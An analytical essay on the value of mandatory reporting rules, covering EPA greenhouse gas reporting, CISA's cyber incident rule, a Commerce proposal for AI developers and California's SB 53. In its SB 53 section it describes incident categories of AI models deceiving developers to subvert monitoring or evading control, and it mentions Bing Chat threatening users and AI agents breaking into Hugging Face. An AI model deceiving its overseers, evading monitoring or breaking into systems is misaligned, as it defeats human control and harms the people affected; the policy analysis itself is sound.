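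Many oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to keep the program rather than repeal it. The National Association of Manufacturers warned, in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*, that companies doing business overseas could lose a reliable, regulator-vetted reporting system. But according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), the industry was also pressing EPA to weaken a 2024 revision that required more complete methane figures. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times under the new methods, while another expected an increase of about 16%. A larger correction would make the new figures more valuable to a regulator but also more embarrassing to the companies.

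In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later action. Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the repeal by the new deadline, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final repeal by early December. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes states expanding their own requirements, which suggests that at least some of them find the information useful.

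The federal decisions that the data could inform have been disappearing faster than the reporting program. Congress postponed the methane charge to 2034. Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* reports that in February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of the 2024 power plant standards and proposed to repeal all its remaining greenhouse gas standards for such plants. If EPA isn't going to regulate, the reports have little value for its decisions, though they could still matter to Congress, the states or a later administration.

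### Counting the benefit once

EPA's difficulty in 2009 was partly an accounting problem. When a reporting duty leads to a better rule, the benefits appear in the analysis of that rule. Crediting them to the reporting duty as well counts them twice, but leaving them out makes the duty appear to have costs and no benefits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency may later regulate methane leaks in an industry. The rule would cost 40 and bring benefits of 100 if leaks are high or 10 if they are low. The agency thinks there is a 30% chance that they are high. It could first require reports that cost 5 and reveal whether leaks are high or low.

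Without reports, the rule's expected benefit is 37 (30% of 100 plus 70% of 10), which is less than its cost of 40, so the agency doesn't regulate. With reports, it regulates only when leaks are high, for a net gain of 60. The reports are therefore worth 18 on average (30% of 60), or 13 after subtracting their cost of 5.

Suppose the reports arrive, leaks turn out to be high and the agency adopts the rule. The agency correctly calculates that the rule has a net benefit of 60. If it also credits that 60 to the reporting duty, its two analyses add up to a gain of 115 (60 + 60 − 5), but society is only 55 better off. If it credits the duty with nothing, the duty shows a loss of 5, and an official who looks only at that figure will want to repeal the duty, even though the agency would not have adopted the rule without it.

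The expected value of sample information, which is 18 here, avoids both errors and is the right figure for deciding whether to require the reports. The 60 is the right figure for deciding whether to adopt the rule once the reports have arrived and the money for them has been spent. The two figures should not be added together. A later total of the benefits of both measures should count the 60 once and subtract the 5.

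It is also a mistake to look for the value of a reporting duty only in the rules that follow it. Let the chance of high leaks be 50% instead of 30%:

| | 30% chance of high leaks | 50% chance of high leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's choice without reports | No rule | Rule |
| Expected net benefit without reports | 0 | 15 |
| Expected net benefit with reports, before their cost | 18 | 30 |
| Value of the reports | 18 | 15 |
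| How the reports help | The agency adopts a good rule | The agency avoids a bad rule |

In the right-hand column, the agency would have regulated even without the reports, so none of the rule's benefits can be credited to them. The reports are valuable because, in the half of cases where leaks are low, the agency drops a rule that would have cost 30 more than it was worth. Agencies don't usually write impact analyses for rules they never adopt, so anyone looking for the reports' benefits in later rules would find none.

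For the same reason, the 2016 landfill standards count toward the value of greenhouse gas reporting only to the extent that EPA would have written worse standards, or none, without the data.

### What EPA would have to estimate

To calculate such a figure for a real program, EPA would have to name the decisions that the reports might affect, including those of Congress and the states. For each decision, it would need to estimate what officials would do without the reports, how likely the reports were to change their minds, and how much better the new choice would be. It would also have to account for other sources of the same information.

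The hardest of these things to estimate may be the chance that anyone will act. In the 30% example, the agency always regulates when leaks are high. If a change of government might prevent that, the value of the reports falls in proportion to the chance of action, and they cover their cost only if that chance is above about 28% (5 divided by 18). In 2009, EPA would have had to publish its view of how likely future administrations were to regulate each industry, and opponents could have accused it of making up its mind in advance. An agency that wanted the data could also inflate their estimated value by listing many rules it might write.

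EPA could instead use break-even analysis to calculate how large a rule's unmeasured benefits must be to cover its cost. Reporting costs about 12 cents for each ton of emissions reported in 2023, so the data would not have to improve climate policy much to justify that cost. Even a rough calculation would give readers more to judge than a verbal list of benefits.

Whether an agency prices a benefit also depends on policy. In 2009, EPA thought benefits it could not price were enough to justify a reporting rule, but in 2025 it judged that further collection brought no additional benefit to its statutory work relative to the cost. EPA's recent decision to leave health benefits unpriced in an air pollution rule was also a policy choice. A sound estimate of the value of information would make it harder to treat an unpriced benefit as zero, but it would not protect a reporting duty from a government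 that does not intend to use the reports. Such a government could correctly put its own chance of acting on the reports close to zero, which would give them almost no value for its own decisions.

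## Cyber incident reporting and the proposed US rule for AI developers

In 2024, two more federal agencies proposed reporting rules whose benefits they could not put a dollar value on. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wanted companies to report serious cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department wanted AI developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. CISA had a clearer idea of who would use its reports, because attackers often use the same method on many victims, and a warning would help the later victims.

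### Who reports, and what it costs

The federal government already had more than three dozen requirements to report cyber incidents, but no agency saw attacks across all of the country's critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, banking and health care. Congress addressed this in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule that implements the law, would give an organization 72 hours to report a substantial incident after reasonably believing one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. An incident is substantial if it causes a major loss of data or systems, seriously affects safety, disrupts business, or gives attackers access through a compromised supplier.

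CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations and assumed that 5% of them, or 15,812, would report an incident each year. Reports of ransom payments and follow-up reports bring the total to 210,525 between 2026 and 2033, or about 26,000 a year. No comparable program existed, so CISA also tried rates of 2% and 10%, which give totals of about 84,000 and 464,000 reports.

The estimated cost is $2.6 billion over 11 years:

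| Cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Covered organizations read the rule | 502 |
| Other businesses check whether it applies to them | 432 |
| Covered organizations review the requirements each year | 122 |
| Organizations write the reports | 79 |
| Organizations preserve records of incidents | 306 |
| Help desk calls and enforcement | 4 |
| Government runs the program | 1,175 |

Writing the reports accounts for 3% of the estimated total cost. CISA expected 12.9 million businesses to spend about 15 minutes each determining that they don't have to report, which would cost more than five times as much as all the reports. But CISA may have underestimated the cost of the reports. It assumed an incident report would take three hours at $86.29 an hour, but the people who know most about an attack are usually busy stopping it during the first 72 hours.

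### The argument for the benefits

CISA described the benefits qualitatively. In its account, a company reports an attack, and CISA compares the report with others and finds a flaw that attackers are exploiting. CISA then warns other organizations and the software's maker, and some of them fix the flaw before the attackers reach them. CIRCIA requires CISA to share anonymized warnings and publish quarterly summaries. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, and companies get some legal protection for submitting them, so reporting is less risky for a company than it is under section 8(e) of the chemical law.

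Cyber incident reports have value of information in the ordinary sense, but mostly for other organizations choosing which flaws to fix first. That benefit doesn't depend on officials later tightening or loosening a rule. Officials could also use the reports to pursue criminals and decide where to spend money on security.

CISA's best evidence concerned the last step, in which organizations act on its warnings. The security company Bitsight found that organizations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued a warning about it, and about 2.7 times as likely if there was sustained discussion of it on social media. But CISA presumably warns about the most dangerous flaws, which many organizations would hurry to fix anyway. It also already issues these warnings using voluntary reports and other sources. Only the additional or earlier warnings that result from mandatory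 reporting can be attributed to the rule, and CISA did not estimate how many there would be.

### The break-even calculation

OMB's Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't price an important benefit. For a rule meant to prevent incidents, the calculation is

incidents to prevent each year = annual cost ÷ loss per incident

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had used the method for rules against terrorist attacks, which are rare and enormously costly. CISA considered using it for its cyber incident reporting rule and published the necessary figures, but asked for comments instead of giving a result.

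The cost is $244.6 million a year at a 2% discount rate. For losses, CISA used a study by the Cyentia Institute of 1,893 incidents between 2012 and 2021. The typical loss, measured by the geometric mean, was $266,000. The ordinary average was over $25 million, because a few losses were huge. CISA suggested that the 95th percentile, $52 million, might best represent a substantial incident. The division is then simple:

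$244.6 million ÷ $52 million = 4.7 incidents a year

$244.6 million ÷ $266,000 = 920 incidents a year

| Loss per incident | Incidents to prevent each year | Incident reports for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 (typical) | 920 | 17 |
| $25 million (average) | 9.8 | 1,600 |
| $52 million (95th percentile) | 4.7 | 3,400 |

With CISA's suggested figure for the loss from an incident, the rule covers its cost if every 3,400 incident reports prevent one incident. With the typical loss, every 17 reports would have to prevent one, a rate almost 200 times higher.

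The $52 million figure is too high for an average reported incident. If all 15,812 incidents a year cost that much, the total would be $822 billion. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a report for Congress, cites an estimate of just over $450 billion for all cybercrime in the United States in 2024. The rule could still cover its cost by preventing a few very large incidents. But the Cyentia data include only 96 losses of $52 million or more in ten years, so preventing 4.7 a year would mean preventing about half of them. The true share would be smaller, since the data leave out incidents with undisclosed losses.

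CISA's annual figure spreads the cost over 11 years, but the reports would arrive only in the last eight. To cover its cost by 2033, the rule would have to save about $340 million in each of those eight years, equal to 6.5 incidents at $52 million each.

These results make it plausible that the rule is worth its cost, because even the corrected target is small compared with national losses from cybercrime. But they don't show that the rule would meet the target, since they don't include an estimate of how many incidents each report prevents. CISA quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this kind of result a conditional justification, meaning a statement of what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the cost. Jaikaran raises a related question for Congress about whether CISA can produce useful intelligence from the reports at all.

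### Objections and delay

Industry groups mostly objected to the rule's scope and to duplicate reporting. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, urged CISA in *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644* to avoid redundant reports and focus on the organizations and incidents that matter most. In *Docket No. CISA–2022–0010*, it asked CISA to limit "substantial" incidents to those with a demonstrable impact, and to confirm that service providers need not file separate reports about their customers' systems. Scott Algeier, who directs an information-sharing group for technology companies, told The Record that the final rules should not divert resources to compliance work with "no clear security benefit".

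A narrower definition of an incident would save less money than these objections suggest. Writing reports and preserving records together account for about 15% of the estimated cost, and CISA would need most of its staff and computer systems even if it received fewer reports. A narrower definition could also cause CISA to miss a pattern, since several minor incidents may be the first sign of a large campaign. The stronger argument for narrowing the definition is that a large number of trivial reports could make the useful ones hard to find, though CISA expected software to help with that.

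The complaint about duplication is more convincing, because a second copy of the same report adds almost no information. Electricity companies, for example, already report cyber incidents under mandatory standards. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) called for CISA to work with energy regulators so that one report could satisfy all of them. The proposal allows this if the other agency collects substantially similar information on a similar schedule and has an agreement with CISA. CISA could not say how much that would save because it had not yet made the agreements.

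CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised that the final version would fit with existing requirements. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. More than four years after Congress passed the law, it has produced no mandatory reports from private companies, so its benefits are still only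 predicted.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful AI models. Commerce published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. A company would have to notify the department each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

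After a notification, Commerce would send the company questions about its training plans, its security, who owned the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

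The proposal did not require companies to run those tests, so a developer that chose not to test for a danger would have had no result to report, as with section 8(e) of the chemical law. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it suits a rule that requires advance notice because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

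Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It did not break down the hours, convert them to dollars or estimate the benefits. At CISA's rate of $86.29 an hour, the reports would cost about $431,000 a year, or $29,000 and 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Even ten times that cost would be trivial for companies that can afford such training runs. The dollar estimate excludes the government's own costs and the damage that could result from a leak of the information, which Commerce described as extremely sensitive.

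Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defense, so it described how the reports would serve that purpose. Officials would use them to decide which models were reliable and secure enough for military products, whether the government should encourage the development of particular models, and whether it should invest in defenses against dangerous ones. But Commerce didn't say which test results would lead to which actions, or how likely any action was. Its general aim was to keep the government up to date on the AI industry. It had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so the new reports would have been worth only what they added to the survey answers.

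The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could try again. CISA's rule has survived the change of president, though with a long delay, because Congress required it.

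### How the user changes the estimate

| | Cyber incident rule | AI developer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | 316,244 organizations covered | 0 to 15 companies |
| Timing | 72 hours after an incident, 24 hours after a ransom payment | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months |
| Estimated cost | $244.6 million a year | 5,000 hours a year |
| Main users | Other possible victims, then officials | Federal officials |
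| Sharing | Anonymized warnings required | Confidential |

Each reporting schedule suits its users. A warning about an attack in progress may be useless after a week, but an official planning defense investments can wait for a quarterly report. Notice six months before a training run would also give officials time to prepare for the model.

The value of a report also depends on who receives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer finds a way around its model's safeguards that also works on four other companies' models. Each of those companies faces a 5% chance that someone will use the method within a year to cause $100 million in harm. A company that knows about the method can reduce that chance to 1%.

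| Who gets the report | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The four other developers | 4 × 4% × $100 million | $16 million |
| Officials with a 1% chance of changing a decision, for a gain of $100 million | 1% × $100 million | $1 million |
| Officials who would do the same thing anyway | 0% × $100 million | 0 |

Under the Commerce proposal, the first row would normally have been unavailable. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. Commerce would also find it harder than CISA does to pass on warnings, because at most 15 companies would be reporting and the others might guess which one an anonymized warning came from.

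The break-even point also depends on who uses the reports. If the reports cost companies $431,000 a year and only officials see them, they need at least a 0.43% chance each year of changing a decision and producing a $100 million gain to justify their cost. If other developers receive warnings, one discovery like the one in the example every 37 years would cover the cost.

Break-even analysis is least informative when the possible harm is extremely large. If an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, reducing its annual probability by less than one in two million would be enough to cover the reports' $431,000 cost. Almost any inexpensive form would pass that test, even if nobody read it. To justify a particular form, its supporters have to explain how a report would lead someone to prevent the disaster.

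## California's SB 53, a law written to produce evidence

While the Commerce Department's proposal stalled, California enacted its own reporting law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. Its supporters are unusually clear that the information is meant for whoever writes the next AI law.

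### From a veto to a reporting law

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

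Besides objecting to the bill's lack of evidence, Newsom complained that it applied strict standards to the largest models even when people used them for basic tasks, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leading AI experts had helped craft it and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

After the veto, developers still held much of the evidence and had no duty to share it. Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the results that June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which developers publish information about their systems and others check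 it. They counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms. Because the existing evidence was so limited, they also recommended several kinds of "evidence-generating policy" to help the state make better decisions later.

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to draw on those recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

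Commentators with different politics describe SB 53's purpose in similar terms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls disclosure a way to build the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the reporting provisions as a way to give policymakers what they need to refine their laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they act too late. It says SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence for later rules. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the 2025 one, so it is good evidence of what the approach was meant to achieve but weaker evidence that the approach will work.

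The legislature's reasons were more mixed. The act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include a need to alert policymakers to serious risks and to give the government "timely and accurate information". But they also mention accountability, competition and public trust, and say that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish or face a penalty, which should affect their conduct directly.

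### How much evidence a rule should need

Newsom's veto message was part of a wider call for evidence-based AI policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it. The best argument for this is that a strict rule can be hard to undo. The California Report, which Bommasani later helped write, similarly warns that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time.

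Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. The existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, launched successfully nine times before it exploded.

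Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a nutrition label is a process requirement. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

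"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 regulatory goals that would generate evidence. Roughly compared, SB 53 contains a version of four: plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It partly covers another four by requiring some basic facts about each model, summaries of internal risk assessments, disclosure of any outside evaluators' involvement, and publication of some of the documents. It leaves out the other seven, including model registration, documentation of computing use and shutdown procedures, and regular reports on how people use a model after release.

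The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. They found its proposals too vague, and warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also pointed out that five of the article's 17 authors had commercial ties that it did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

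The main disagreement is about what a government should do before the evidence arrives. A legislator who won't support a strict rule without strong proof resembles the target-risk regulator in EPA's toxicity study. Tests looked so valuable for that regulator partly because it would not act without them. A legislator who weighs costs and benefits might adopt a provisional rule now and use the reports to tighten or relax it.

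Casper and colleagues are probably too confident that process rules have little downside. They say a badly drawn threshold would mean some extra paperwork, which they call practically negligible. But under the old US chemical law, a duty to report dangers gave companies a reason not to look for them. Casper and colleagues' list addresses this by requiring developers to carry out risk assessments as well as report them. A legislature that adopts only the reporting requirement would give developers the same reason not to look.

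They also consider the objection that evidence-seeking rules are a slippery slope to stricter ones. They answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. This is convincing if policymakers weigh the information sensibly. But developers have a reasonable complaint if one alarming report can lead to a costly rule regardless of how many such reports are false alarms.

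In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues questioned whether disclosure and similar rules are feasible when experts have not agreed on how to measure qualities such as safety, and when it is unclear which part of government could enforce the rules. SB 53 avoids the measurement problem by letting each developer describe its own methods. As a result, officials may be unable to compare developers, and comparison was much of what made the Toxics Release Inventory effective.

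### What the state receives

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives most of the confidential reports.

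| Duty | Who must comply | Who gets the information | When | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days | Whether legislators should set minimum standards |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of a model's release | Whether customers should use the model |
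| Internal-use risk summary | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | None stated |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery | Emergency response, and later changes to the law |
| Whistleblower report | Employees may report, and developers may not retaliate | Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues | At any time | Whether to investigate or sue |

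The last column is mostly inference, because the act rarely connects a report to a decision. The clearest exception is an annual review of the definitions that determine which companies have to report. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must review recent evidence each year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act doesn't require a similar review of which incidents companies have to report.

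The framework explains how a developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Legislators could compare several frameworks and turn the best practices into minimum standards. The Attorney General can also sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the framework is useful even if the law never changes.

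Transparency reports from smaller frontier developers, which cover the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, are unlikely to affect safety policy. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

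A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so the public gets no report on a powerful model used only by the developer's own staff. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The confidential risk summaries are supposed to fill this gap, so they may contain the most useful information California receives.

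The internal-use summaries are also the hardest reports for a legislator to see. The act allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the annual reports to the Legislature don't have to cover them. Confidentiality would matter less if the Office of Emergency Services could act on a worrying summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt the use of a model. The office might find another lawful way to warn the Governor, but the act doesn't set one out.

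Incident reports reach lawmakers by a clearer route. Beginning January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report is meant to inform decisions about whether to change the law. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which could help someone prevent immediate harm.

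Removing names and combining incidents could make the annual report less useful for that purpose. A legislator might learn that two models had deceived their developers without learning which safeguards had failed. The office can send individual reports to the Legislature, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

### Which incidents count

The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

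1. Someone accesses, alters or extracts a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this leads to a death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model kills or physically injures someone.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

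SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

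Three of the four categories therefore require harm to have happened, and two require death or bodily injury. The second category can involve property damage alone, but on a natural reading the damage has to exceed $1 billion. If a spy copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, although the state might want to know about it before the spy uses the model. If a model breaks into a bank's computers and causes $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

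The state is likely to hear about the most serious harms anyway, because journalists and emergency services would notice an event that killed more than 50 people. A report might still identify the model responsible or explain how the event happened, but it would come too late to inform any decision that could have prevented it.

Only the fourth category can give a warning before anyone is harmed. It applies only if the developer notices the deception, decides that no test was designed to produce it, and judges that it demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. Because the developer makes these judgments first, the state may never learn about a case that the developer considered too minor. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first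 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The regulator example from the first section shows how much the threshold can matter. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is, the harm would be 100, which a rule that costs 15 can prevent. The reporting probabilities below are invented.

| | Only severe harm reported | Near misses reported too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if the technology is dangerous | 5% | 80% |
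| Chance of a report if it is safe | 0.5% | 20% |
| Probability of danger after a report | 53% | 31% |
| Probability of danger if no report comes | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| Value of the reporting duty | 0.4 | 4.1 |

A report of severe harm is stronger evidence than a report of a near miss, but in most years the regulator receives no such report. Its absence barely lowers the regulator's estimate of the danger. Near-miss reports are noisier but worth more than ten times as much, because if the technology is dangerous, the regulator is far more likely to receive one than a report of severe harm. The table also overstates the value in the first column, since it assumes that the rule can still prevent all of the harm after a severe incident.

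The lowest reporting threshold is not always best. If safe technologies produced near-miss reports as often as dangerous ones, even a large number of reports would be worthless. A good threshold limits reports to events that are much more common when something is seriously wrong, such as a model disabling its own monitoring.

### Assessing less and reporting less

A developer can limit what California learns by assessing less. The duty to report on internal use requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Transparency reports similarly cover the assessments a developer made under its own framework. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself, including the thresholds that determine when a model needs closer examination.

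A developer that promises to test every internal model for the ability to evade human control must run those tests or break the law. If it promises to test only models that score above a high threshold on other tests, most of its models may never need to be tested for that ability. The developer can also choose a reasonable reporting schedule longer than three months.

Several parts of the act make this strategy riskier. A developer can't quietly weaken its framework, because it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A thin framework would also stand out beside those of competitors. And the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

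Casper and colleagues expect this kind of publicity to improve behavior, because a company has a reason to manage its risks better when the public and the courts can examine its records of them. They also note that without a duty to keep such records, companies tend to avoid writing dangers down, since lawyers can use the documents against them. This is an argument for a direct effect on behavior, though the paper is mainly about producing evidence. It would apply more strongly to California if SB 53 set a minimum amount of assessment.

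The penalties are small. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. If an honest report would delay a product and cost the developer $20 million, the fine alone would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out, though the damage to the company's reputation might. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties don't apply to them.

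The state may have trouble finding violations. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

An employee can reveal an assessment that a company suppressed or explain why it never made one. But SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A company that wants to assess less may also employ fewer people in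 the protected jobs, leaving fewer employees covered when tips are most needed.

Qualifying employees can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, who can fix a problem without a government decision. Like incident reports, whistleblower reports to the state are summarized in anonymized form for the Legislature each year from January 2027.

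### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The three states' laws share much of their structure, but some of the differences affect what officials will learn.

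New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. As in California, the reports are exempt from public records law.

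The shorter deadline is valuable if the office that receives the report can use the extra 12 days, for example to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. If the office only files the report for an annual review, an early and less complete account has little advantage.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register with a new state office, which opened an online registration portal in November 2026. If a registered developer reports no incidents, officials at least know that it had a duty to report them. California has no such registry, so when a company there reports nothing, officials can't be sure whether it had nothing to report or believed that the law didn't apply to it.

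Illinois went further than California on verification. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, explains that Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction did. The annual audits address ARI's main complaint about SB 53 and could make it harder for developers to hide that they are assessing less. But if auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors and independent verification organizations, so it may be moving in the same direction.

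LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that all three laws require developers to report incidents, but none specifies what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. An initial report may be only a short description. If the developer deletes the model's logs before officials ask questions, officials may never learn whether the cause was a rare accident or a flaw that affects many models. Those two causes could require very different rules.

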